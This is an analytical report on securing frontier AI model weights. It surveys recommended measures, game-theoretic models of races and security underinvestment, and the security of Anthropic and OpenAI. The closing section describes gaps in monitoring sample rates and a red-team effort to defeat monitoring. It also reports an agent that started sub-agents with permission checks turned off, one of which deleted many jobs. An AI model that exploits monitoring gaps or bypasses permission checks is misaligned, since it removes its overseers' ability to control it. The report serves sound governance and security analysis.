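OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, calls for stronger safeguards after the year's incidents. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants better monitoring, security and incident response, and names insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as long-standing problems. Where the table names OpenAI, the measure matches one of these broad aims rather than a specific control.

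RAND has also been working on a separate SL3 standard. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July meeting on data centre security lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre but gives only the title, so the RAND entries below come from the 2024 report.

The cost ratings are rough judgements for a large developer, because hardly anyone has published measurements.

| Measure | Mainly stops | Money | Staff time | Friction | Delay | Can a developer add it later? | Recommended by |
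|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast software updates | Criminals using known flaws | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Yes | RAND; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Hardware login keys and strict identity checks | Password thieves | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes | RAND; Guo and Tomlinson; OpenAI |
| Few copies of the weights, centrally managed | Hackers who find a forgotten copy | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Yes | RAND (critical) |
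| Few people and programs with access; a second person's approval | Password thieves; insiders acting alone | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | RAND (critical); Guo and Tomlinson; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Tools for using a model without being able to copy it | Insiders; hijackers of staff laptops | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Yes, by changing research software | RAND (critical) |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default, with a low cap on clusters that don't serve the public | Remote thieves; models copying themselves | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | RAND (caps at SL4) |
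| Monitored logs of people and agents | Thieves who need time; agents exceeding their task | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Yes | RAND; Guo and Tomlinson; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Sandboxes, separate credentials and an emergency stop for agents | Agents exceeding their task | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Anthropic (restrictions on agents); OpenAI |
| Isolated management network | Intruders spreading through a cluster | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Yes | Foundation for American Innovation |
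| Outside testing | Attackers about as skilled as the testers | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Yes | RAND (essential) |
| Full insider programme | Insiders; some foreign agents | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Yes, but slowly | RAND (SL3) |
| Confidential computing | Remote hackers; cloud administrators | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Yes, if the chips support it | RAND (SL4); Guo and Tomlinson |
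| Weights on networks with no outside connection | Nearly all remote attackers | Medium | High | High | High | Partly | RAND (SL5); Thiergart and colleagues |
| Shielded buildings and tamper-resistant chips | Top-priority state operations | High | High | Medium | High | Mostly not | Thiergart and colleagues |

RAND, NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI all want tighter access control and better monitoring. They differ more on limits on outbound data. RAND reserves hardware-enforced caps for SL4, while Anthropic uses outbound limits itself but doesn't include them in its recommendations to the industry. Only RAND asks for tools that prevent copying, which it considers critical.

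Some of these gaps are weak evidence of a measure's value. Guo and Tomlinson leave staff and buildings to another NIST project, and RAND wrote its list two years before the incidents with agents. Anthropic also indirectly endorses much of RAND's list by recommending roughly SL4 for more dangerous models, since SL4 includes everything required at lower levels. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which protect most, so the number of organisations recommending a measure is a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

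Recommendations differ more for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for them, while Thiergart and colleagues name a developer approaching that capability as a primary use case for SL5. Unlike SL4, SL5 requires specially shielded buildings and a new generation of chips. Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so its recommendation could rise if those attackers include the most capable states. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that SL4 is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and that Anthropic does not promise to reach it alone.

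### What every developer should have

These measures pass both tests for a baseline, because they stop common or severe attacks at little cost:

- **Updates and logins.** Install security updates quickly, and require hardware keys for staff and strict identity checks for programs.
- **Few copies.** Keep weights off laptops and in a few managed places. Protect checkpoints as carefully as finished models.
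- **Few readers.** Remove standing access that people and programs don't need, and require a second person to approve access to the weights.
- **Outbound limits.** Block outbound traffic by default and set a low cap wherever a cluster doesn't serve the public.
- **Monitoring.** Keep logs that neither staff nor agents can change, and make someone responsible for acting on alerts. Include evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.
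- **Limits on agents.** Give each agent its own short-lived credentials, test agents in sandboxes without internet access unless someone justifies an exception, and practise stopping them all.
- **An isolated management network.** This protects the controls that could otherwise give an intruder a whole cluster.
- **Outside testing.** Hire a competent team to try to break in, and set deadlines for fixing what it finds.

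Tools that prevent copying of model weights partly qualify for a baseline. Most employees only need to send text to a model or fine-tune it, and giving them a restricted tool for this should be fairly cheap. Researchers who study the weights directly are harder to accommodate, and switching them to restricted tools may take months.

Anthropic had to pause most new features to carry out measures similar to this baseline. That doesn't show the baseline is too demanding, because the company was doing a lot of work at once, on systems already in heavy use. A newer developer could build in most of these protections as it grows. A developer that has put off the work for years should expect more disruption, mostly delays.

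RAND noted in 2024 that many organisations, including some that don't develop frontier models, already used many of the lower-level measures. Outside testing is also becoming regular practice. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to challenge its defences in its next security sprint. These examples suggest that the individual measures are practical, though they don't show that every developer has the full set.

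### Necessary for some models, but expensive

A full insider programme, confidential computing on every machine that handles weights, and the rest of SL4 fail the second test. Each takes a lot of specialist work or disrupts research, and a developer working alone would bear the whole burden. They may still be essential. Two-person approval doesn't stop two colluding employees, and a low cap on outbound traffic is impractical for a busy public-facing service, so a developer whose model would attract a foreign intelligence agency needs more than the baseline.

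RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, but says developers that need to move up several levels within a few years should start on the slowest measures early. Better-protected chips and staff vetting are the clearest examples.

Confidential computing is the measure most likely to move into the baseline. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but in mid-2024 they thought it was not yet ready for production. The small performance losses that Asad and Grunseid have since measured are encouraging. If those results hold across thousands of chips and the software becomes easier to set up, the main remaining work will be checking the programs that run inside the protected area.

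### Still unproven

Forensic watermarks and fake copies of the weights may be cheap, but nobody has shown that they work well enough for a baseline. RAND left out some other AI-specific methods, such as model pruning (removing parts of a model), because there was little evidence that they helped.

Thiergart and colleagues require developers to hold outside training data in a separate area until automated tools and people have checked it for hidden attacks. They admit that the best available tools can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. Holding the data separately is a sensible precaution, but data that passes the check may still contain an attack.

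Current chips may also let an attacker extract data by combining operations that are each permitted on their own. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. One is a research design in which the accelerator checks the order of its tasks. The other allows only pre-checked bundles of operations, which avoids waiting for chip makers but may complicate the developer's software. The tamper-resistant modules proposed in *AI Security Priorities* could eventually protect weights where today's enclaves aren't secure enough. These are still research projects, so a developer can't be expected to have them.

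### Is theft worth preventing if open models are close behind?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months from benchmark scores. Rivals can also narrow the gap through distillation. Guo and Tomlinson cite cases flagged by Anthropic in which attackers used large numbers of automated queries to clone models. A developer may therefore see little reason to slow down its own researchers to protect a model that others will roughly match within months.

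This is a good argument against the most expensive protections for models that are already on sale. *AI Security Priorities* says that theft could erase years of technological advantage, but that estimate looks too high for a model already on sale if an open model will catch up within months. RAND itself sees no value in guarding copies of a model whose weights are public. By the same reasoning, an old closed model that the best open ones have clearly overtaken doesn't need SL4 protection.

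But Raschka compared open models with closed models that the public can use, and a thief inside a developer's network can take one that hasn't been released. If its release were still six weeks to six months away, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-4, the stolen model would be roughly four and a half to nine months ahead of the best open one. Distillation can't easily close that gap, because outsiders can't query a model they have no access to. Distillation also requires another training run, while a thief with enough chips can run the stolen model immediately.

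A lead of a few months may also become more valuable. Anthropic treats progress at twice the expected rate as one sign that AI is dramatically accelerating its own development. At that rate, a model three months behind would lack what used to be six months of progress. A state that stole the leading model could use it for its own AI research immediately, without waiting for an open model to catch up.

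Thieves can strip the safeguards from a stolen model, or steal a "helpful-only" version that has none, but people can strip the safeguards from open models too. Theft therefore adds only the unrestricted use of whatever the newest model can do and open models can't. The harm is small if the newest model is just slightly better at tax law, but if it can find software flaws that nobody else can find, a few months of use without safeguards could do a lot of damage.

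The objection therefore affects which models should get the costly measures, and unreleased and helpful-only models should come first. It matters much less for the baseline, since most baseline measures also protect customer data, make sabotage harder and limit what agents can do. A developer would want them even if every model it had released were free to download.

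## How competition changes the decision to adopt security

A large developer can afford every measure in the baseline, but whether it adopts one depends on what it gets in return and on what its rivals do. Economists have studied similar choices by airlines, car owners and ordinary companies, and other researchers have modelled AI developers racing each other. These models use simplified or invented numbers, not data from AI developers, but they are still useful for working out which measures a developer would adopt alone and which it would put off even if it would be better off if everyone adopted them.

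### What the developer gains and what everyone else gains

A developer that prevents a theft keeps its lead and avoids a scandal that could bring lawsuits, lost customers and closer attention from regulators. A company that cares only about profit will pay for these benefits.

Much of the benefit of security goes to people other than the developer, though. A criminal group could use a stolen model against hospitals or banks that have never dealt with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely. The victims might never learn which model the criminals used, and the developer can't pay more in damages than it owns. Because of that limit on damages, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect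 companies to give too little weight to the largest harms.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities can make it rational for companies to spend less on security than would be best for society.

Security can benefit others far more than the person who pays for it. LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars, makes stealing any car riskier because thieves can't tell which cars have one. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites a study by Ayres and Levitt which found that an extra LoJack in a high-crime area could bring society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. The owners who paid for the devices received less than 10% of the total benefit.

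Many people at AI companies care about harm to others as well as profit, and Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case.

### How much would a company spend if it had no rivals?

The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a company with one set of information to protect. Without extra security, an attack succeeds with probability *v*. *L* is the loss from a breach, already multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability of success to *S(z, v)*. The company chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

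[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the company reaches that point long before its spending equals the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function *S*, the best amount is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

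In one example, a breach is certain without extra security and would cost $400,000. The company does best to spend $100,000, which halves the probability of a breach. Another $100,000 would lower the probability from 50% to 33%, reducing the expected loss by only about $67,000. The company therefore spends only 25% of the original expected loss, well under the ceiling.

In the second family, information that is almost certain to leak may not be worth protecting, because moderate spending barely changes the odds of a leak. This may be true of some research methods, which can spread through conversation.

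A hypothetical developer with a 10% chance of a theft that would cost it $2 billion has an expected loss of $200 million, so it should spend at most about $74 million on security. Suppose the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to other people. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) showed in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* that counting such damage raises the best level of spending by at most about 37% of the expected harm to others, or $736 million here. The best amount for society could therefore be as high as $810 million, but the developer has no financial reason to spend more than $74 million.

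The 37% limit doesn't always hold. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of the model, reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to many other functions, while Willemson and Hausken found exceptions. Several of the original assumptions also fit frontier developers badly:

- Gordon and Loeb assume that money buys protection smoothly, with no large fixed costs. Half a shielded room offers no such protection.
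- They exclude catastrophic losses and national assets, and so leave out the thefts that most worry governments.
- They treat the threat as fixed, although a more capable model attracts better attackers. Attackers also respond to defences. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender's spending on AI gives the attacker more to gain from AI that wears those defences down.
- They consider a single period and leave out any advantage from being first.

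The last omission matters most here, because the main drawback of security for a developer is often delay, and how much the delay matters depends on the competition.

### Two rivals that would both be better off secure

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning. A set of security measures would cut a developer's risk of theft from 20% to 5%, and a theft would cost the victim 40. But the measures slow development. If only one developer adopts them, its chance of winning falls to 40% and its rival's rises to 60%. If both adopt them, the delays cancel out and each still has a 50% chance.

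| A | B | A's expected winnings | A's expected loss from theft | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Secure | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Insecure | Insecure | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Secure | Insecure | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Insecure | Secure | 60 | 8 | 52 |

If B is insecure, A gets 42 by staying insecure and 38 by adopting the security measures. If B is secure, A gets 52 by staying insecure and 48 by adopting them. A therefore does better without the measures whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stay insecure and get 42 each, although they would each get 48 if both adopted the measures. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

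A developer will secure alone only if

winning chance lost to delay × prize < cut in theft risk × its own loss from theft

The right-hand side is 15% of 40, which is 6. With a prize of 100, a developer will adopt security alone if the delay lowers its chance of winning by less than 6 percentage points. It would accept a measure that lowers its chance by 3 points, but not one that lowers it by 10.

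This rule leaves out harm to outsiders. If a theft also caused 200 of damage to other people, A's measures would save them 30 on average, five times what A saves for itself. The rule also overstates the two developers' combined loss from delay, because B gains every point that A loses. A might reply that it would use the prize more responsibly than B. If so, it matters somewhat to the world who wins.

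A bigger prize can make developers more careless if the loss from theft doesn't grow in proportion. If both double, the limit stays at 6 points. But if most of the loss comes from a scandal, with a fixed loss of 40 whatever the prize, doubling the prize lowers the limit to 3 points.

How close the race is probably matters more. A month's delay could lose the leader many points if its rival is a month behind, and almost none if the rival is a year behind. Askell and colleagues likewise note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

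The good outcome, in which A and B both adopt the security measures, also depends on there being no third competitor. A developer outside the agreement that doesn't adopt the measures gains on both A and B. If A and B each lose more than 6 points as a result, they are worse off than if neither had adopted the measures, even if both fully keep to the agreement.

### When a thief can rob the rival instead

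In that example, A's loss depends only on its own security. But suppose A loses 40 because a new competitor runs stolen weights. If B's model is about as good as A's, a thief could create the same competitor by stealing from B.

Call the probability of that *q*. A's security prevents the loss only if the thief doesn't get equivalent weights from B, so the value of securing falls from 6 to 6 × (1 − *q*). Beside an insecure rival, with a 20% risk of theft, it is worth 4.8. Beside a secure one, with a 5% risk, it is worth 5.7. This divides security measures into three classes:

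| Winning chance lost by adopting alone | What the developer does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.8 points | Adopts the measure whatever its rival does | Adopted alone |
| 4.8 to 5.7 points | Adopts it only beside a secure rival | Adopted if the rival adopts |
| More than 5.7 points | Leaves it out even beside a secure rival | Needs enforcement or subsidy |

A developer would very probably adopt quick software updates and hardware login keys on its own. Moving all research onto networks with no outside connection probably needs enforcement or subsidy, since it disrupts so much work. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development, and argues that the time and expense give companies the wrong incentives. Tools that let researchers use weights without copying them may fall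 between these two kinds of measure, depending on how much they slow a particular company.

Measures that need enforcement can still benefit both developers. If theft from either one hurts both, each gets 35.6 when neither secures and 46.1 when both do. The gain is 10.5 rather than 6 because each developer's security now also protects the other. If the measures also cost money, both developers would still benefit as long as each paid less than 10.5. If they had to pay more than that, the only reason to adopt the measures would be to reduce harm to other people.

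The range in which a developer follows its rival is only 0.9 points here, but it widens against stronger attackers. If the measures cut the risk from 60% to 10%, as they might against a state, securing would be worth 8 points if the rival is insecure and 18 points if it is secure. Knowing that a rival will adopt the same measure is therefore most useful when the measure defends against attackers who would otherwise probably succeed.

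The problem gets worse as the number of insecure rivals grows. If there are five, each with an equivalent model and a 20% risk of having it stolen, A's measures are worth only about 2.

These figures assume that the models are equally good. If A is far ahead, a thief who robs B gets a less valuable model, so A keeps nearly the full benefit of its own security. B has less reason to secure its model, because a thief who has already robbed A doesn't need it. The leader may therefore protect itself while the companies behind it don't.

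A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise to adopt a security measure only if rivals do. Trust between developers is enough if each would want the measure once its rivals were secure. Otherwise, each would prefer to break its promise once the others had kept theirs, so someone has to check compliance and enforce it.

### Airlines, viruses and burglar alarms

Kunreuther and Heal analysed this kind of problem for airlines that check bags for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage is still at risk from bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had started its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection.

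In their two-airline model, *p* is the chance of a disaster from an unscreened bag of the airline's own, *q* the chance of one from an unscreened transferred bag, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of screening. An airline screens whatever the other does if *c* is below *pL*(1 − *q*). If *c* is between that and *pL*, it screens only if it expects the other to. In their example, *p* is 20%, *q* is 10% and *L* is 1,000:

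| Cost of screening | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both airlines screen |
| 180 to 200 | Both screen or neither does, depending on what each expects |
| 200 to 280 | Neither screens, though both would be better off if they did |
| Above 280 | Neither screens, and both are better off that way |

Identical companies all make the same choice. If they are stuck without screening when it costs between 180 and 200, a few may be able to lead the rest to adopt it by going first. Heal and Kunreuther showed in *Interdependent Security: A General Model* that the smallest group able to tip everyone into adopting is also the cheapest to persuade. With so few frontier developers, that group might be only one or two companies. Tipping doesn't work when screening costs between 200 and 280, because each airline would rather not screen even if the other does.

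Kunreuther and Heal assume that two disasters are no worse than one. That is a reasonable simplification for an airline but questionable for model weights, because a second theft may give a model to a second group with different plans. Protecting one developer's weights can therefore still be valuable after another's have been stolen.

They also contrast airlines, where a bomb can destroy only one plane, with computer networks, where a virus on one unprotected computer can infect all the others. As the number of unprotected computers grows, each owner's reason to pay for protection shrinks towards zero. Weight theft is more like the virus, because a single theft can create a new competitor for every developer.

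Burglar alarms have the opposite effect. If one of ten houses has a visible alarm and a burglar picks at random among the other nine, each of those nine has an 11% chance of being robbed, up from 10%. Every new alarm gives the remaining neighbours more reason to buy one. Similarly, a state that wants any frontier model may target the least secure developer, which would push less secure developers to catch up. But a developer worried about competition from stolen weights gains little if the thief robs another developer instead, since it will face that competition anyway and avoids only the scandal of having lost its own weights.

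### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most influential model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

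When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, it adds a risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with *μ* = 1 therefore choose a safety level of one half.

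Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For *μ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
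| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely in all of these cases. More teams also make it more likely, except that they can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This suggests that keeping capabilities secret could make a race less reckless, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

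This model doesn't include theft. A team that causes a disaster loses its own prize, so it has a strong reason to keep some precautions, but a developer whose weights are stolen may still win the race while other people suffer most of the harm. The incentive to neglect security could therefore be even stronger than the incentive to neglect safety. The model also assumes one race with one winner, while today's developers sell successive AI models and several of them make money.

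*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market size affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The paper is about existential risk, so this result applies to weight security only by analogy.

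### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues ask when companies will cooperate on responsible development, meaning that each keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety and security. They identify five conditions that help, which correspond to numbers in the example with A and B:

| Condition | What it means for A |
|---|---|
| High trust | A thinks B is more likely to secure |
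| Shared upside | A gets more than 48 if both secure |
| Low exposure | A gets more than 38 if it secures alone |
| Low advantage | A gets less than 52 if it stays insecure beside a secure rival |
| Shared downside | A gets less than 42 if neither secures |

If A thinks B will secure with probability *p*, A should secure only when 48*p* + 38(1 − *p*) is greater than 52*p* + 42(1 − *p*). The left side is 4 lower for every value of *p*, so A does better by not securing even if it is certain that B will secure. To change A's decision, something has to raise the payoff from securing, relative to not securing, by more than 4.

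Trust does help with measures that reduce a developer's chance of winning by a smaller amount. In the version where a thief can rob either developer, suppose a measure lowers the adopter's chance of winning by 5.4 points. By adopting it, A gains 0.3 overall if B adopts it too and loses 0.6 if B doesn't, so A should adopt it if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will.

Real developers have some advantages over A and B. They deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks an agreement can expect retaliation, and Askell and colleagues think single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is. Being first may also matter less than developers believe, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Drug companies also have strong reasons to hurry, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation,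 liability and customers penalise them for failures.

Retaliation is particularly difficult with security, though, because a company must first notice that a rival has cheated, and outsiders can't see how many people can copy a developer's weights or how low its outbound limit is. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes each company understands what the other is doing. The model also treats cooperation as all or nothing, whereas a developer can adopt a measure on most of its clusters and quietly exempt the busiest one.

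### Rivalry can also reward security

So far, competition has mostly discouraged security, but a developer also has more to lose from theft when it has strong rivals, especially if one of them is the thief. In the original example, a developer benefits from adopting security alone, even with a 10-point delay, once it would lose more than about 67 from a theft. A theft that gave a rival the whole lead could easily cause a loss that large.

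Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* applies this argument to countries. It argues that trillions of dollars of American investment would achieve nothing if China could steal the weights or the key methods. It also criticises the leading companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups", which suggests that rivalry had not produced enough protection.

Rivalry does seem to make developers more secretive. By 2023, frontier developers had become reluctant to share even basic details such as a model's architecture or training compute, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better methods were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Withholding a paper takes a developer very little time, so one would expect a racing company to do it. This secrecy is only weak evidence that the company would also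 accept slower research to keep out an intruder.

Secrecy can also make everyone less safe. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability and can warn others about it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals the laboratory's progress to a rival, who may then speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but also makes each warning more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. A narrower confidential channel can reduce the problem. A developer might be equally reluctant to report an attempted theft if doing so revealed that it had a model worth stealing.

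Customers are another source of pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing businesses. Accidents such as bad advice to customers cost those businesses money, and a business with fewer accidents can take sales from the others. The businesses therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the businesses.

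Tsoy's main model is only loosely analogous to weight security. It has a single provider, so developers don't race each other, and extra safety never makes the AI less useful. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. Business customers have good reason to pay for protection of their own data, which many baseline measures also provide. They have much less reason to pay for measures that only protect weights, because the model still works for them if someone steals a copy. Askell and colleagues add that customers can't reward a safer product if they can't identify it.

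Better security might even intensify the race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, another forum post, argues that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model, so securing the weights makes winning more valuable. The post calls this effect plausible, not likely, and doesn't claim that weight security does more harm than good.

Several analyses of races between countries cite the risk of theft as a reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that theft could let rivals close a gap at little cost, while a project too secure to spy on might provoke them into military action. In one set of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a competitor whose opponent holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. One reason to doubt that a lead would last is that rivals might steal the weights or less valuable secrets. Participants in simulations also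 seem to expect theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists the theft of weights or methods among the most common events in all its games. This is evidence that players considered theft a sensible move, but it doesn't show how often theft happens in practice.

Rivalry thus gives developers a reason to guard their weights, especially when the measures take little time or the developer is a leader with a lot to lose. This reason is weakest when preventing theft would slow a developer down in a close race. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagrees with people who think that protecting AI from sophisticated state attackers is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth the effort, though he considers their view reasonable. He thinks weights in particular are a good thing to protect. Even if he is right, a developer acting alone may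 not find that protection worthwhile.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies and industry groups had set them up because they believed the market alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards. Falling a few weeks behind probably hurts an AI developer more than it hurts companies in those fields, so there is little reason to expect the market to do better in AI.

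## What developers have adopted and what they have made conditional

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted many of the cheaper security measures, but both probably remain vulnerable to theft by a capable state. Anthropic has also said which protections it will provide regardless of what its rivals do, and which it recommends for the whole industry but does not itself promise to provide.

### How secure are OpenAI and Anthropic?

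The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify this (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters via The Jerusalem Post).

Two former US officials criticised OpenAI and Anthropic on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said they "could do a lot more" and should be required to. Faisal adds that Neuberger thought the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk.

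Anthropic replied that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair objection to a precise rating. But Anthropic's own security standard suggests a similar assessment, because it excludes insiders with access to the weights from the threats it addresses and so covers only part of SL3.

The rating is harder to check for OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into the company in September. SL3 should hold against larger, well-funded teams, so a successful break-in by three people is a bad sign. But an intruder can get into part of a company without reaching its model weights. Rao also reported that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, which companies run to find weaknesses before criminals do.

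Other outside estimates are similar. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most developers at SL2 or SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The article also mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. These estimates may all draw on the same few public facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

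### What Anthropic says it can't stop

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the company says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. As in February, it excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new combinations of unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

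Anthropic presumably hasn't inspected its rivals' internal systems, so its claim about the industry has the same weakness it sees in RAND's rating. Its admissions about its own security are better evidence, since a company has little reason to understate its defences.

The August report lists the same ten controls as February's. Anthropic removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. A caveat might be minor, such as an exception for a few old machines, or serious, such as a busy cluster with no limit on outbound traffic. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a model that can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time but hadn't requested one for this report, according to the blogger Zvi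 in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding compute from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It is also blocking easier ways to obtain its models' abilities, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

One of those routes is distillation. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Claude Fable 5, it also protects the notes the model writes between tool uses, because they are valuable training material. A smaller model paraphrases any notes that are between 50 and 500 tokens long.

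Anthropic tested the defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The defences made the transcripts clearly less useful for improving coding and hacking skills, but results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them. They are still a good example of security that competition encourages, because they protect the developer's lead and don't slow down its researchers.

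Anthropic also has to protect a model more capable than any it sells. Zvi discusses "Model 2", which the company describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to keep for internal use. On a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A state that wants Model 2's abilities can't buy access or wait for a release, so it has more reason to steal the weights.

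### Lapses in overlooked places

The August report also describes failures of much simpler controls. Anthropic uses models to check records of how its own staff and systems use AI, but the share it checks varies enormously, according to ai.rud.is:

| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other outputs with written reasoning that involve tools | 5% |
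| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a single harmful exchange has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If a model misbehaves in 500 exchanges, each sampled independently at that rate, the probability that at least one reaches the monitor is 63%. The monitor must then still recognise the misbehaviour. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models were all in the category sampled at 0.2%.

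A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. In February and March, a staff member from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Anthropic wasn't logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee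 or all activity on sensitive clusters.

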